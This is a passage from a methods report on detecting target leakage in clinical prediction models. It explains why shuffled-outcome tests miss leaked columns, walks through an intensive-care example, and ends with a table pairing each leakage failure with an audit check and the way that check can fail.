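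Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients died and a leaked flag marks exactly those 20. Shuffling assigns the 20 deaths to patients at random while the flags stay where they were. On average, only 0.4 of the new "deaths" will have the flag, the same 2% rate as among everyone else. In symbols, if $\tilde Y$ is the shuffled outcome, $L$ the leak and $X$ the other columns, then

$$P(\tilde Y=1\mid X,L)=P(Y=1).$$

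Shuffling the outcome breaks its link to every column, including leaked ones, so a table with a perfect leak passes the shuffled-outcome test as easily as a clean table.

Bogdan and colleagues ran this test on their intensive-care data. The AUROC fell to 0.548, which they took as evidence against systematic leakage. But the test could not flag the breathing-support column in the same data. After shuffling, about 66% of the 74 ventilated patients would count as deaths on average, the same share as in the whole group. The researchers had planned in advance to repeat every model without that column, and they treated those models as their main results because of the column's 72-hour definition and how sharply it separated deaths from survivors. They also acknowledge that shuffling doesn't settle whether columns covering a period of time reveal something about the patient's care.

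Variants of the test have the same limit. *KANEL* (2026), a drug-screening study, randomised half the labels to test for chance correlations or possible leakage, and one model's AUROC fell from 0.91 to 0.67. AUROC would also fall for a model that relied on a leaked column. The software package in *bioLeak* (2026) can compare shuffled labels with a model's existing predictions, without retraining. According to its documentation, this comparison doesn't distinguish real signal from leakage.

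Shuffling the outcomes does catch leaks that the training procedure recreates from whatever outcomes it receives. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) lists above-chance accuracy on random labels as a sign that developers selected columns using test outcomes. Shuffling also catches target encoding computed on the whole table, because each row's average includes that row's own shuffled outcome.

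To catch these faults, the auditor has to shuffle the outcomes before repeating every step exactly as the developers ran it. Shuffling after the columns have been selected or encoded would hide the faults. The test also normally misses duplicate rows, because the two copies of a patient usually receive unrelated outcomes.

### Matching each failure to a check

SHAP is still useful for choosing where to start. In the intensive-care study, breathing support dominated the SHAP chart of the models that included it, so an auditor would have had good reason to look up its definition first. When there are 500 columns to review, this ranking saves time, as long as the auditor also checks the columns with low SHAP values.

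| Failure | Check | How the check can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Several columns share a leak, so each bar is short | Train on each column alone, then remove the whole group and retrain | Nobody identifies the full group |
| Retraining or the choice of SHAP version moves credit to a harmless-looking proxy | Look up the storage time of every column, whatever its rank | The timestamp belongs to an earlier version of the value |
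| Proxies remain after developers delete a leak | Try to predict the deleted column from the others | Legitimate columns predict it too |
| Unrealistic rows distort a score or cancel it out | Run the model on records as they stood at prediction time | The hospital has neither saved records nor reliable storage times |
| A supplier hides the leak | Run the supplied model on the hospital's own saved records | The supplier switches models during the audit |
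| Patients appear in both training and test data | Search for repeated patients and split by patient | Near-copies have different identifiers |
| Column selection or target encoding uses test outcomes | Scan the code, then shuffle the labels and rerun every step | The auditor shuffles after the faulty step |
| A strong leak affects few rows | Compare outcome rates for each value and inspect the largest single-row SHAP values | The sample contains too few of those rows |
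| A leak makes sense to the reader | Judge the column by its storage time, not its plausibility | Staff recorded the time inaccurately |
| Someone calculated the label from the inputs | Compare the labelling rule with the label, or obtain independent labels | Nobody kept the rule |
| A column is available in time but marks people who already have the condition | Define whom the prediction is for and exclude everyone else | Gaps in the records leave some of them in |
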